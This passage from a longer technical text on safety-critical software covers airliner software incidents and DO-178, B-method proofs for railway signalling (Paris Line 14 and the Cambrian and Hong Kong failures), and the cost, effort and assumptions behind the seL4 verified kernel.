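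The record also depends on what counts as a software failure. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a shifting wind. One main landing gear leg touched down about nine seconds before the other, and the wheels skidded on the water instead of spinning up. In terms of the table above, A was true and B and C were false, so the spoilers stayed down, as specified. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Daniels cites Warsaw as a case in which the software carried out requirements that were unsafe in a situation nobody had foreseen, a problem that verification could not have found.

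Rushby argues that this pattern is general, and that essentially all failures of flight software come from improper requirements and none from programming errors. Most of the effort under DO-178 goes into checking code against requirements, so if the standard works, the remaining mistakes should be in the requirements.

The evidence for this is limited because manufacturers do not publish their internal fault records. Outsiders learn about a fault only when it causes an incident that someone investigates. Rushby relied on incident reports and anecdote. Two Australian investigations show how well his observation holds up.

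On 1 August 2005, Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, a Boeing 777, was climbing out of Perth when its instruments warned that it was flying both too fast and too slowly. The autopilot pitched the nose up, and the speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the upset to the unit that measures the aircraft's motion. The unit had six accelerometers, more than it needed, so that it could keep working if one failed. One had failed in 2001, and the software had correctly ignored it for four years. When a second failed during this flight, the software excluded the second but started using the first again, and sent false acceleration readings to the autopilot and the flight computers. Aviation Today (2010) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator,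 ordered every 777 operator to install upgraded software.

According to the investigators, the supplier had tested the software against its original requirements, which did not include this sequence of failures. That fits Rushby's observation only loosely. The software had a fault, since nobody wanted it to use data from an accelerometer that it had already recorded as broken. If every case the requirements omit counts as a requirements error, few incidents will count as coding errors.

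On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it twice pitched sharply downwards. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many because they hit the ceiling.

Three units supplied the flight computers with the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The computers compared the three values and normally used the average of two. If one of those two jumped away from the middle value, the computers ignored new readings and kept the last good average for 1.2 seconds. This usually handled brief errors, as intended, but on this flight one unit sent repeated false spikes. The computers accepted a second spike because it arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as they returned to live data. They calculated that the aircraft was close to stalling and pushed the nose down.

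Here the fault was in the method's design, so the case supports Rushby well. Airbus redesigned the method. The investigators knew of no other such event in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. They could not establish what had corrupted the unit's data, but a particle striking a chip was one possibility.

### Dissimilar computers

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's control inputs into commands to the control surfaces. The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers and three spoiler and elevator computers. The two types use different processors and separately written software, so if a fault stops every computer of one type, the other can still control the aircraft. The Boeing 777 instead runs the same source program, built with different compilers, on three makes of processor. This protects against a faulty chip or compiler but not against a fault in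 the program.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment tested how much protection separately written programs give. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Over a million inputs, six versions never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 130 that their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent.

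The same data also show that diversity helps. An average single version failed about 700 times in a million. Three versions chosen at random and combined by majority vote would have failed about 37 times, a nineteenfold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30. Any one of the six versions that never failed would have done better than the vote, if anyone could have identified it beforehand.

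Rushby instead favours a simple monitor that checks the main software's outputs against the aircraft's basic safety requirements. When the monitor raises an alarm, other systems ignore those outputs. A monitor can be simple enough that engineers have good reason to think it has no faults. They can then multiply the chance that the monitor has a fault by the main system's failure rate, without assuming that two sets of programmers make different mistakes. But the monitor may shut down a system that was working.

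### The Airbus A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down without a command at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's account, reproduced by the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, reports that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pitch-down probably happened while control was switching from one elevator and aileron computer to the other.

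Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that L104, one version of the software for these computers, was vulnerable to solar flares on one type of hardware. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same hardware did not have the problem.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive the same day. It required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and soon afterwards that fewer than 100 still needed work. On most of the affected aircraft, engineers could load the previous software version, L103+, which Airbus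 estimated would take three hours of labour. ch-aviation reported that some older aircraft needed replacement computers.

The suspected mechanism is a single event upset, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Daniels (2026) writes in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that he and his colleagues kept three copies of every critical value in the Airbus A380's landing gear system, one of them with all its bits reversed. If a particle changed one copy, the program could detect the mismatch and restore the value from the others. Airliners also compare the outputs of several computers, since a particle is unlikely to upset two of them in the same way at once.

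Daniels suspects, though he calls this a guess, that L104 added a function that lacked enough protection of this kind and that the other channels did not cross-check. The safety board's later factual report lists the software's design only as a possible contributing factor, and the board's investigation is still open. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, also relies on Airbus's preliminary assessment. It allows airlines to install approved versions other than L103+. Nobody has published proof that radiation caused the JetBlue incident.

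Like several Shuttle faults, the suspected problem came from a change to working software. Thousands of aircraft had the same update, so they all became suspect at once. The remedy was quick because the airlines had an earlier version with a good record and could keep aircraft on the ground while installing it.

### Why the record is good

At higher levels, DO-178 requires more evidence that the software is correct, but the hazard analysis requires a lower failure rate. Nobody can run a test long enough to show that the rate is below one failure per billion hours, so it is unclear why meeting 66 objectives would achieve that rate when meeting 57 would not.

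Rushby's answer, like the conservative Bayesian calculation, starts from the probability that the software is perfect. Perfect software never fails, so

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and rely on testing to reduce the probability that it will fail. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely on DO-178 to reduce the probability that the software is imperfect. Under the aviation approach, more evidence of correctness lowers the expected failure rate because it lowers the chance that the software has a dangerous fault at all.

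Taken literally, this would mean that a Level A program has only a one in a billion chance of being imperfect, which Rushby does not believe. He pointed to one accident with serious injuries and several incidents involving software that had flown far fewer than a billion hours. He thought the real failure rate of recent software might be around one in ten million hours, or worse. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft heavily, though they don't count this toward DO-178 compliance. If that testing limits the second term to one in a thousand, DO-178 only has to keep the chance of imperfection below one in 10,000.

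Even that may be too optimistic. If only one Level A program in 10,000 were imperfect, it would take tens of thousands of them in service to account for the handful of faulty ones that investigators have already found.

Other industry practices probably account for some of the record. Investigators study accidents and incidents thoroughly, and their findings are used in later standards. Airliners resemble one another and change slowly, and a few experienced companies build most of their systems. Rushby worried that outsourcing to newer suppliers was weakening some of these protections. Pilots have also rescued aircraft from software failures, as on the 777 near Perth, and Daniels suspects that aviation has relied on automation less than people think.

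Since nobody has measured what each objective contributes, a regulator trying to save money could remove one that matters. Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would take an existing open-source program through Level D verification, while another took it through Level C and then did the extra work for Levels B and A. Comparing the faults found with the effort spent at each stage would show how many more faults the higher levels uncover for the extra effort.

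## Railway signalling and the B method

Railway signalling is one of the main industrial uses of formal verification, partly because its software can stop the trains if something goes wrong, whereas an airliner's software has to keep working until the aircraft lands. It also helps that engineers can state the software's main guarantee in one sentence: two trains never occupy the same stretch of track.

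Signalling software decides which trains may move, how far and how fast. Older systems divide the line into fixed sections and allow only one train in each at a time. Newer systems receive each train's position and speed by radio and calculate a safe gap that moves with the train. Both must also enforce speed limits and keep trains on conflicting routes out of the same junction.

The guarantee is short because a train can go only where the rails go. Engineers can describe its position by a section of track, and each section is either occupied or free. The software still needs a lot of code to calculate where every train is and how much distance each needs to brake, but engineers can check all of it against the same short statement. Such a statement would be much harder to write for an airliner landing in a shifting wind, as the Warsaw accident showed.

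A stopped train is the railway's safe state. If a radio message goes missing or two computers produce different results, the software withdraws permission to move and the trains brake. Programmers therefore don't have to work out the best response to every fault, as long as the software detects the fault and stops the trains. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, and an AI system may or may not have one.

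Stopping the trains has drawbacks. Passengers may wait in tunnels, staff have to direct trains by spoken or written instructions, and eventually someone has to start the trains again.

### How the B method works

The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial devised the B method in the 1980s. Engineers who use it start with a mathematical model of what the program must do and turn the model into code in small steps, proving each step correct.

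The first model has variables that describe the situation, operations that change the variables, and an invariant, which is a statement about the variables that must always be true. A software tool reads the model and generates proof obligations, the mathematical statements that someone must prove to show that the model is consistent. One obligation is that the invariant holds at the start. Each operation then has an obligation of the form

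(invariant holds before) and (operation runs) ⇒ (invariant holds after).

The tool proves most obligations automatically, and engineers guide it through the rest. They then refine the model by replacing part of it with something closer to a program. Each refinement creates new obligations to show that the detailed version does only what the previous one allowed. Together, these proofs show that the last version does only what the first allowed. A translator can then turn the last version into code in an ordinary programming language, usually Ada.

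### A toy example with two trains

Suppose two trains, X and Y, share one section of single track. The model has one variable, T, which is the set of trains allowed in the section. The invariant is that T has at most one member, or |T| ≤ 1. At the start, T is empty. There are two operations:

- Request(t): if T is empty, add train t to T and show it a green signal. Otherwise, show it a red signal.
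- Leave(t): remove train t from T.

This model has three proof obligations, which a tool would prove without help. At the start |T| = 0, so the invariant holds. Request changes T only when T is empty, which makes |T| = 1. Leave never makes T larger.

If the engineer forgot to check that T is empty, the proof obligation for Request would be that |T| ≤ 1 implies |T ∪ {t}| ≤ 1. This is false, because if X is in the section and Y asks to enter, T would then have two members. The proof fails, and the engineer finds the mistake before anyone has written any code.

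The engineer next replaces the set T with a number, n, which is easier to store, and links the two versions by stating that n is 0 when T is empty, 1 when T contains X, and 2 when T contains Y. Request now checks whether n is 0. Leave sets n to 0 only if n is the number of the departing train. Without that condition, a stray message that Y had left would set n to 0 while X was still in the section. T would still contain X, so n and T would no longer match, and the obligation for this refinement would fail.

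The proofs are about n and T, which may not match the real trains. If the computer restarts while X is in the section, it sets n to 0, as the model requires, and shows Y a green signal. The trains can then collide even though every obligation has a proof. To prevent this, an engineer has to realise that the section may be occupied at start-up and add a rule, such as keeping both signals red until staff have checked the track.

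### Paris Métro Line 14 and later lines

Engineers first used formal proof on a Paris railway in the 1980s, for the speed-control system of the RER A, a busy regional line. They wrote the software by hand and proved properties of the finished code, as the seL4 kernel's developers later did with C code.

For Line 14 of the Paris Métro, a driverless line that opened in October 1998, engineers derived the safety-critical code from B models. *B in Large-Scale Projects* (Essamé and Dollé, 2006) describes this as the first successful industrial use of B. The engineers wrote about 110,000 lines of B, which produced 86,000 lines of Ada and about 29,000 proof obligations.

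In *Scalability of Formal Methods*, Mentre (2014) reports that engineers on B projects proved every proof obligation. They had to guide the tool through 3.3% to 8.1% of the proofs, or 1,400 to 2,200. The higher figures roughly fit the number of obligations on Line 14, so the tool probably proved about 92% of that line's obligations automatically.

After the proofs, neither testing nor passenger service revealed a bug in the code generated from B. More than ten years after the line opened, the software was still at version 1.0. These reports come from people who develop or teach the method, and they do not cover the line's other software.

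Neither the operator nor the supplier appears to have published what the Line 14 software cost. The best available figures are for later projects and give labour rather than money. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes one project with 158,000 lines of Ada and 43,610 proof obligations. The tool proved all but 3.3% of them, and proving the rest took 4.6 person-months, or about 15 proofs per person per working day.

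The same post breaks down the work on New York's Canarsie line, which finished in about 2006. The on-board program alone was larger than all of Line 14's safety-critical software. Writing the requirements in formal notation took 28 person-months, while refinement, guided proof and functional testing took nine person-months each. Half the effort went into stating precisely what the software should do, and only a sixth into the proofs.

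These four phases add up to 55 person-months for more than 86,000 lines, or over 70 lines per person per working day, compared with industry figures of 3 to 12 for Level A airliner software. The comparison favours B, because a translation tool generated the Ada code and the person-month total may leave out work such as independent assessment. Even so, the figures don't suggest that proof made signalling software unaffordable.

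Proving that a program is correct does not show that the data describing a particular line, such as where its sections and junctions are, is correct. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, by Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, describes this problem on the San Juan metro. Siemens had proved the control software with B, but the proofs relied on assumptions about the track layout that engineers had to check separately. The tool Siemens used for its proofs ran out of memory on about 80 of these assumptions, so the researchers checked them with another tool, ProB.

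### Safety Integrity Level 4 and the European standard

Rail engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. SIL 4 corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per billion hours under the European train control rules quoted in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). Aviation regulators set the same figure for catastrophic failures, and testing cannot demonstrate it in either industry. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* lists 186,440 lines of safety-critical Ada and 62,056 proofs for one SIL 4 project, the section controllers of an airport shuttle line at Roissy, near Paris.

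The current European standard for rail software is EN 50716, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023). It replaced EN 50128, which countries had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw. Like DO-178, it prescribes methods instead of a failure rate for the software. Its tables list the same techniques for SIL 3 and SIL 4, even though SIL 4 has a stricter target.

The standard highly recommends formal proof at SIL 3 and SIL 4 but does not require it. A supplier can use static analysis instead, as long as it also tests the program and measures how much of the code the tests exercised. CENELEC warns that there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety-related software has no faults, especially faults in its specification and design.

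The standard also advises against AI and machine learning at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4, so a supplier that used them would have to justify the choice in writing. EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body, describes a draft amendment that would explain that this advice does not strictly apply to support tools. The amendment would not change the technical requirements.

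### The speed restrictions lost on the Cambrian line

The Cambrian lines in Wales have used a signalling system without lineside signals since 2011. A control computer at Machynlleth sends each train permission to move and a maximum speed by radio. The driver sees the limit on a screen, and equipment on the train enforces it.

Late on 19 October 2017, a train requested a section of track that it had already released and the computer had since given to another train. The programmers had not foreseen this, but they had designed the computer to restart itself when something unexpected happened. Such restarts occurred 10 to 12 times a year. The trains on the line received no new permissions until the signallers allowed normal working to resume.

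The restart erased seven temporary speed restrictions from the computer's memory. A separate system, GEST, should have sent them again, but the part of its program that did this had stopped working, probably because of a corrupted database entry. The same part also updated the signallers' screen, so the screen still showed the restrictions as active. The signallers compared the screen with a printed list, as their instructions required, and the two matched.

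Four trains ran the next morning without the restrictions, which were there to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. Nobody was hurt, but the fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. Its driver reported a fault with his display, after the three earlier drivers had not reported anything.

RAIB found several causes, but the most important was a gap in the specification. European rules required SIL 4 for speed restrictions. The designers had built GEST to SIL 2 and relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. That check was useful only if the screen got its information by a different route from the one used to send restrictions to the control computer. Nobody had written this requirement down, and the team in Spain that developed the software probably did not know about it.

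The code also could not handle a corrupted database entry, and its alarms monitored the communication links but not the part that stopped. The corruption remains unconfirmed because staff deleted the database and overwrote the logs while restoring the service. The signallers had followed their procedure.

The approval process also missed the problem. Much of the safety case came from a French high-speed line whose system was still in development. Engineers on that project later fixed the weakness by moving the restrictions into memory that survives a restart, but nobody changed the Cambrian system. The independent assessor had asked for evidence of a full assessment of the French version, then accepted a review that the French railway had carried out before the fix.

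After the incident, staff began checking the restrictions independently after every restart. Stewart (2024) announced in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* that Britain's rail regulator had closed the recommendation for a technical fix, more than six years after the incident.

### The Hong Kong test collision

At 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, two trains collided on a crossover near Central station in Hong Kong while the operator, MTR, was testing a new signalling system outside passenger hours. A crossover lets trains change from one track to another. One train was leaving the station at 31 km/h and the other was arriving at 19 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

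MTR was rehearsing the failure of two control computers, with 34 trains on the line. Signalling systems normally have two, and the second holds the same data as the first so that it can take over immediately. The new system had a third, in case both failed. EMSD's *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), the government's inquiry, includes an expert's finding that MTR had asked for this design to meet its strict targets for keeping trains running.

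The contractor, a joint venture between Alstom and Thales, deliberately left some data out of the copy sent to the third computer, so that bad data could not disable all three. The omitted data included information about conflict zones, which are places such as crossovers where only one train may be at a time. The third computer was supposed to rebuild this information when it took over, but a programming error introduced in July 2017 stopped it from running the routine to do so. During the rehearsal, it therefore had no record of a conflict zone at the crossover and allowed both trains to enter.

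The immediate fault was in the code, but the specification was also incomplete. The design documents listed some of the data that the third computer would not receive, but did not mention conflict zones, so the people checking the software had no written requirement about them to check it against. Nobody fully simulated a takeover with trains on conflicting routes before MTR tried one with real trains.

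Management failed too. MTR's independent safety assessor warned in October 2018 that weaknesses in the contractor's safety process could lead to an unsafe event. In February 2019, the assessor called the likelihood of such an event unacceptably high, and it repeated its concerns in March. MTR postponed the system's opening by six months but continued the rehearsals. The assessor's remit covered the system's safety in passenger service, but not whether it was ready for tests with trains. EMSD also criticised MTR for relying too heavily on the contractor.

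The new system was originally due to open in May 2018. According to RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022), MTR later expected to introduce it in 2025 at the earliest.

### What the proofs contributed

Neither investigation describes software built with B, so these failures are not evidence against the method. Proof might have caught the Hong Kong error. If engineers had modelled the takeover as an operation, with the invariant that two trains never share a conflict zone, they could not have proved that the faulty version preserved the invariant. But they would have had to include the takeover in the model, and the design documents had overlooked what it required. On the Cambrian line, the model would have had to allow for one part of the program stopping while the rest continued.

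The strongest evidence for proof on Line 14 is that testers found no errors in the 86,000 lines of Ada generated from B. A safe state can keep a bug from causing an accident, but testers would still notice a train that stopped for no reason. At Microsoft's rate of 10 to 20 errors per thousand lines during testing, that much code would have contained 860 to 1,720 errors. Automatic translation explains some of the difference, because people did not write the Ada themselves, but most of it probably comes from the proofs and the precise requirements they needed. The proofs were practical partly because the main safety property was simple.

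The absence of failures in service is weaker evidence. Twenty trains running day and night for eleven years would accumulate about 1.9 million hours. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate below one in 640,000 hours, but the SIL 4 target is about 1,500 times stricter. Even if the software had contained a few faults, the safe state could also have kept passengers safe. Since suppliers can reach SIL 4 without formal proof, showing how far proof reduces accidents would require comparing similar lines with and without B.

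The safe state protects passengers only while the trains are stopped. The Cambrian computer withheld permission to move during its restart, as intended, but then let trains run without their speed restrictions. In Hong Kong, the third computer was meant to keep the trains from having to stop. Both systems became dangerous when a computer began directing trains with incomplete data, as happens in the toy example when the computer restarts with train X still in the section.

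## The seL4 verified kernel

The main safety property for the Paris Métro fitted in one sentence. The requirements for an operating-system kernel can't be stated so briefly, because the kernel must respond correctly to any request from any program, including programs written to attack it. Between 2005 and 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute, wrote a small kernel called seL4 and proved that its C code does only what its specification allows.

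A kernel shares the hardware among programs, passes messages between them, and keeps them out of one another's data. It runs in the processor's privileged mode, with access to all memory and devices. No other part of the computer can limit the damage from a mistake in the kernel, so one fault there can crash or expose everything.

Heiser (2026) estimates in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems, which have tens of millions of lines of code, contain thousands of faults. Heiser helped create seL4, a microkernel. The designers of a microkernel move as much as they can out of privileged mode, so file systems, network software and device drivers run as ordinary programs. The version that Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe in *seL4* had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language.

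The kernel's small size left less to prove, but the remaining parts depended heavily on one another, so the team also avoided designs that would have made the proof harder. For example, seL4 runs with interrupts mostly disabled and checks for them at a few chosen points, so the proof doesn't have to show that a device could safely interrupt the kernel at any moment. It also gives all free memory to the first program that starts, so the proof has to cover the mechanism for allocating memory but not the decisions about which programs get it.

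### Three descriptions of one kernel

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification states what each request does, using simple mathematical objects such as sets and lists. The executable specification adds how the kernel does it, including the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code, which the team translated into logic using a precise model of the C language.

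The executable specification came from a working prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. Developers could run ordinary programs on the prototype using simulated hardware, and a tool translated the prototype into a form suitable for proof. The developers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C for speed, which took about two person-months.

The proofs connecting these descriptions are written in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step and can fill in some of the easier ones, but people had to find the rest. They proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

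As in the B method, refinement means that the program can do only what the specification allows. But the seL4 team had to verify C that programmers had written for speed, rather than code that a tool had generated from the last model.

A kernel can run for ever, so nobody can compare all its possible histories one by one. The team instead proved refinement one step at a time. Let s be a state of the detailed program and σ a state of the specification, and let R be a relation that holds when the two states match. The proof has to show, for every possible step of the program, that

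R(σ, s) and s → s′ ⇒ there is some σ′ with σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′).

If the two descriptions match before a step, the specification must allow a step after which they still match. So if they match at the start, they match after every step.

### Refinement of a small scheduler

The abstract and executable specifications differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next. The abstract specification lets the scheduler choose any program that is ready to run or leave the processor idle. The executable specification requires it to keep a queue of programs for each priority and search from the highest priority down.

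Suppose program A has high priority, program B has low priority, and both are ready. The abstract specification allows the results {A, B, idle}, and the executable one allows only {A}. Since {A} is a subset of {A, B, idle}, this step passes.

Now suppose A starts waiting for a message but stays in its queue. The abstract specification allows the scheduler to choose only from {B, idle}. If the scheduler takes the first program it finds, it chooses A, which is not in that set, and the proof fails. The code in the 2009 paper avoids this by checking whether each program is ready and removing it from the queue if it isn't.

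Another solution is to keep waiting programs out of the queues. The scheduler then needs no check, but "every queued program is ready" becomes an invariant, and someone has to prove that no kernel operation can break it. The team proved more than 150 invariants about seL4. This took about 80% of the effort in the first refinement proof, and matching up the steps took the rest.

The example also shows how much a specification can leave open. A scheduler that always left the processor idle would be useless, but it would satisfy the abstract description above.

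### Integrity, confidentiality and machine code

A correct implementation of a bad specification is still bad, so the team then proved that, under the specification, a program cannot change data without permission (integrity) or learn information without permission (confidentiality). In seL4, permission takes the form of a capability, an unforgeable token that gives its holder certain rights over one object, such as the right to read a page of memory.

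The refinement proof made integrity much easier to prove. The abstract specification allows everything the C code can do, so proving integrity for the specification also proves it for the code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the integrity proof took 7.4 person-months. They estimate that proving integrity directly from the code would have taken at least ten times as long.

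Confidentiality was harder because refinement does not automatically preserve it. If the specification lets the scheduler run either program A or program B, an implementation could run A whenever a secret bit is 1 and B whenever it is 0. Both choices satisfy the specification, but the programs could work out the secret from which of them ran. The team had to remove such choices from the specification and update the earlier proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. Changing the scheduler and proving confidentiality took another 22.

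This work uncovered many ways for information to leak, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The team dealt with most of them by adding conditions on how engineers must configure the system, and the confidentiality theorem holds only under those conditions.

The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. The team later removed this assumption using tools that compare the compiled machine code with the C code, one function at a time. They found no compiler errors, but did find small differences between their interpretation of the C language and the one the compiler implements.

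Each proof applies to particular processors and settings. The table combines information from seL4's *Verified Configurations*, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, and an August announcement by Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs.

| Processor family | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
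| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes, except an optional fast route for messages | No | No | No |

A separate version of seL4 for real-time systems can guarantee processor time to critical tasks. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that he expected its verification to finish in 2027, but Proofcraft announced in June that verification of the RISC-V version was complete.

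### Effort and bugs found

Klein and colleagues report in their 2014 paper that proving the kernel correct took about nine times as much work as designing and writing it.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design, Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
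| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Integrity proof | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality proof | 3.4 |
| Machine-code proof | 2 |

The 2009 proof, including its libraries, was 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C. Heiser reports that the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

Student projects and work on an Intel version had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the team began the C proof in earnest, and the proof revealed another 144. The total is about 18 defects per thousand lines, so the seL4 programmers, like the Shuttle's, seem to have made mistakes at an ordinary rate, even though they worked from a detailed specification.

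The 16 and the 144 are not a fair comparison of testing and proof, because nobody had tried to test the C code exhaustively. Most of the 144 were simple mistakes, such as typing errors, misread specifications, and changes made in one place but not another. In one case, the hardware returned 0xFF to signal that there was no interrupt, but one line of code checked for zero. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

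The first refinement proof had already exposed most of the errors in the kernel's design. It led to about 500 changes to the two specifications. About half corrected mistakes in the design or its algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since the proof was finished in 2009. The verified code is about 10,000 lines long. The developers are reporting on their own work, but the code and proofs are public, so anyone can look for a counterexample.

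### Cost compared with conventional certification

In 2014, Klein and colleagues put the cost of the kernel and its correctness proof at $362 per line, or about $3.1 million in total. They compared this with certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. An industry rule of thumb put the second-highest level, EAL6, at $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million for a kernel of this size. Even the highest level, EAL7, does not require a proof that the code matches the design. (The 2009 paper gave the rule of thumb as $10,000 per line, which the 2014 paper corrects as a typing error.)

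The proof could be cheaper than a conventional evaluation because a computer checks it. In a conventional evaluation, people write large amounts of evidence about the code for others to review. Much of the spending on seL4 also went into tools that later projects could reuse. The team estimated that building and proving another kernel in the same way would take eight person-years, or $127 per line. Under a standard cost model, the same kernel would take four person-years with ordinary engineering and no special assurance.

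The comparison favours seL4 in some ways. The $1,000 is a rule of thumb, and the $362 covers a research team's labour but not the official evaluation that a customer who needs a certificate would also have to pay for. seL4 looks more expensive than airliner software, since Synopsys put certification at no more than about $200 per line for the most critical code. But NASA spent more than $362 per line every five years just to maintain the Shuttle's software, without adjusting for inflation.

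Whether a proof saves money also depends on what regulators accept as evidence. June Andronick, the head of Proofcraft, wrote in a talk abstract published by seL4 (2026) that the draft European security standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification. The makers of a proved kernel would therefore still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors that the proof already rules out. The committee has since accepted her proposals to add proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality, but the standard is not yet final.

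### The cost of changing verified code

A proof applies to only one version of the code. After every change, a computer rechecks the seL4 proofs, and people have to repair any that no longer hold. The amount of repair depends less on the size of the change than on how many invariants it affects.

Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new request that combined several existing ones took a day to add, and updating the proof took less than a week. Interrupts and a realistic memory system took several person-months to write and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

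The most disproportionate example is the addition of reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message. The kernel creates one whenever a program receives a request and deletes it after the reply. This change affected less than 5% of the code, but re-proving the kernel took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants depended on this. Some of the conditions needed for the new design turned out to be false, so the team had to weaken old invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

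Something similar happened when the team adopted the second solution in the example above, changing the scheduler so that its queues contained only programs that were ready to run. This shortened the longest delay the scheduler could cause, but proving the new invariant and repairing the old ones took nine person-months.

The invariants could also save work. One optimisation shrank from about 20 lines to one because the proof had already established what the other lines would have checked. The developers also no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, and fixing such bugs is a large part of maintaining most software.

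### How proof size grows

In 2015, Daniel Matichuk and colleagues studied how the length of a proof depends on the size of the statement it proves, counting the definitions the statement relies on. Across several Isabelle projects, including parts of seL4, proof length grew roughly with the square of statement size, so a statement twice as large typically needed about four times as much proof.

Heiser cites this quadratic growth as a strong reason to keep a kernel small. If the same growth held for much larger systems, and seL4 took 11 person-years, then proving a system a thousand times larger correct would take a million times as much work, or 11 million person-years.

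The data do not support that calculation. Matichuk and colleagues compared statements within existing projects, none of which was close to a thousand times the size of seL4. They also measured statements rather than lines of code, and a long program can have a short specification. The relationship is a statistical pattern in proofs that people wrote with one tool, so a different tool or a better proof method could change it.

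Engineers can also reduce the effort by dividing a large system into parts. If the effort for a specification of size n is proportional to n², splitting it into k equal and independent parts reduces the total to k(n/k)², or n²/k. With ten parts, the effort falls to a tenth. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the specifications of the parts would probably add up to more than the original. Splitting the system also would not have helped much with seL4, because its functions are too interdependent to separate.

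The pattern is no help, either, in predicting the cost of a proof when nobody knows how to write the statement.

### What the proof assumes

The original proof did not cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code that puts the kernel into the state where the proof begins. It also did not cover the assembly code or the management of the processor's caches, which are small, fast stores of recently used data. The team checked these parts by conventional means. Current proofs still do not cover start-up and apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core.

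The seL4 project has found small defects in every class of unverified code in verified versions of the kernel, including start-up code and code that relied on assumptions about the compiler or hardware. One defect appeared when the team compiled the kernel with CompCert, a compiler that also has a correctness proof, and the kernel crashed. The crash occurred because the instructions for assembling the finished program relied on behavior of the previous compiler that the C standard does not guarantee, not because either proof was wrong.

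Another gap was timing, since the team had proved that every request to the kernel eventually finishes, but not how soon. When they first calculated the longest possible delays, some came to about a second, far too long for many control systems. After redesigning parts of the kernel, they could guarantee a response to an interrupt within about half a millisecond on one processor.

The assumption that the hardware works correctly is the hardest to check. The machine-code proof uses a formal model of what each processor instruction does, but a real chip may not follow the model. Heiser notes that radiation or deliberate manipulation can also make a correct chip misbehave. The models leave out how long instructions take, so the confidentiality proof does not rule out timing channels, in which one program learns another's secrets by measuring small delays. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*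 (Sison, 2026) is partly about time protection, a way for the kernel to block such channels.

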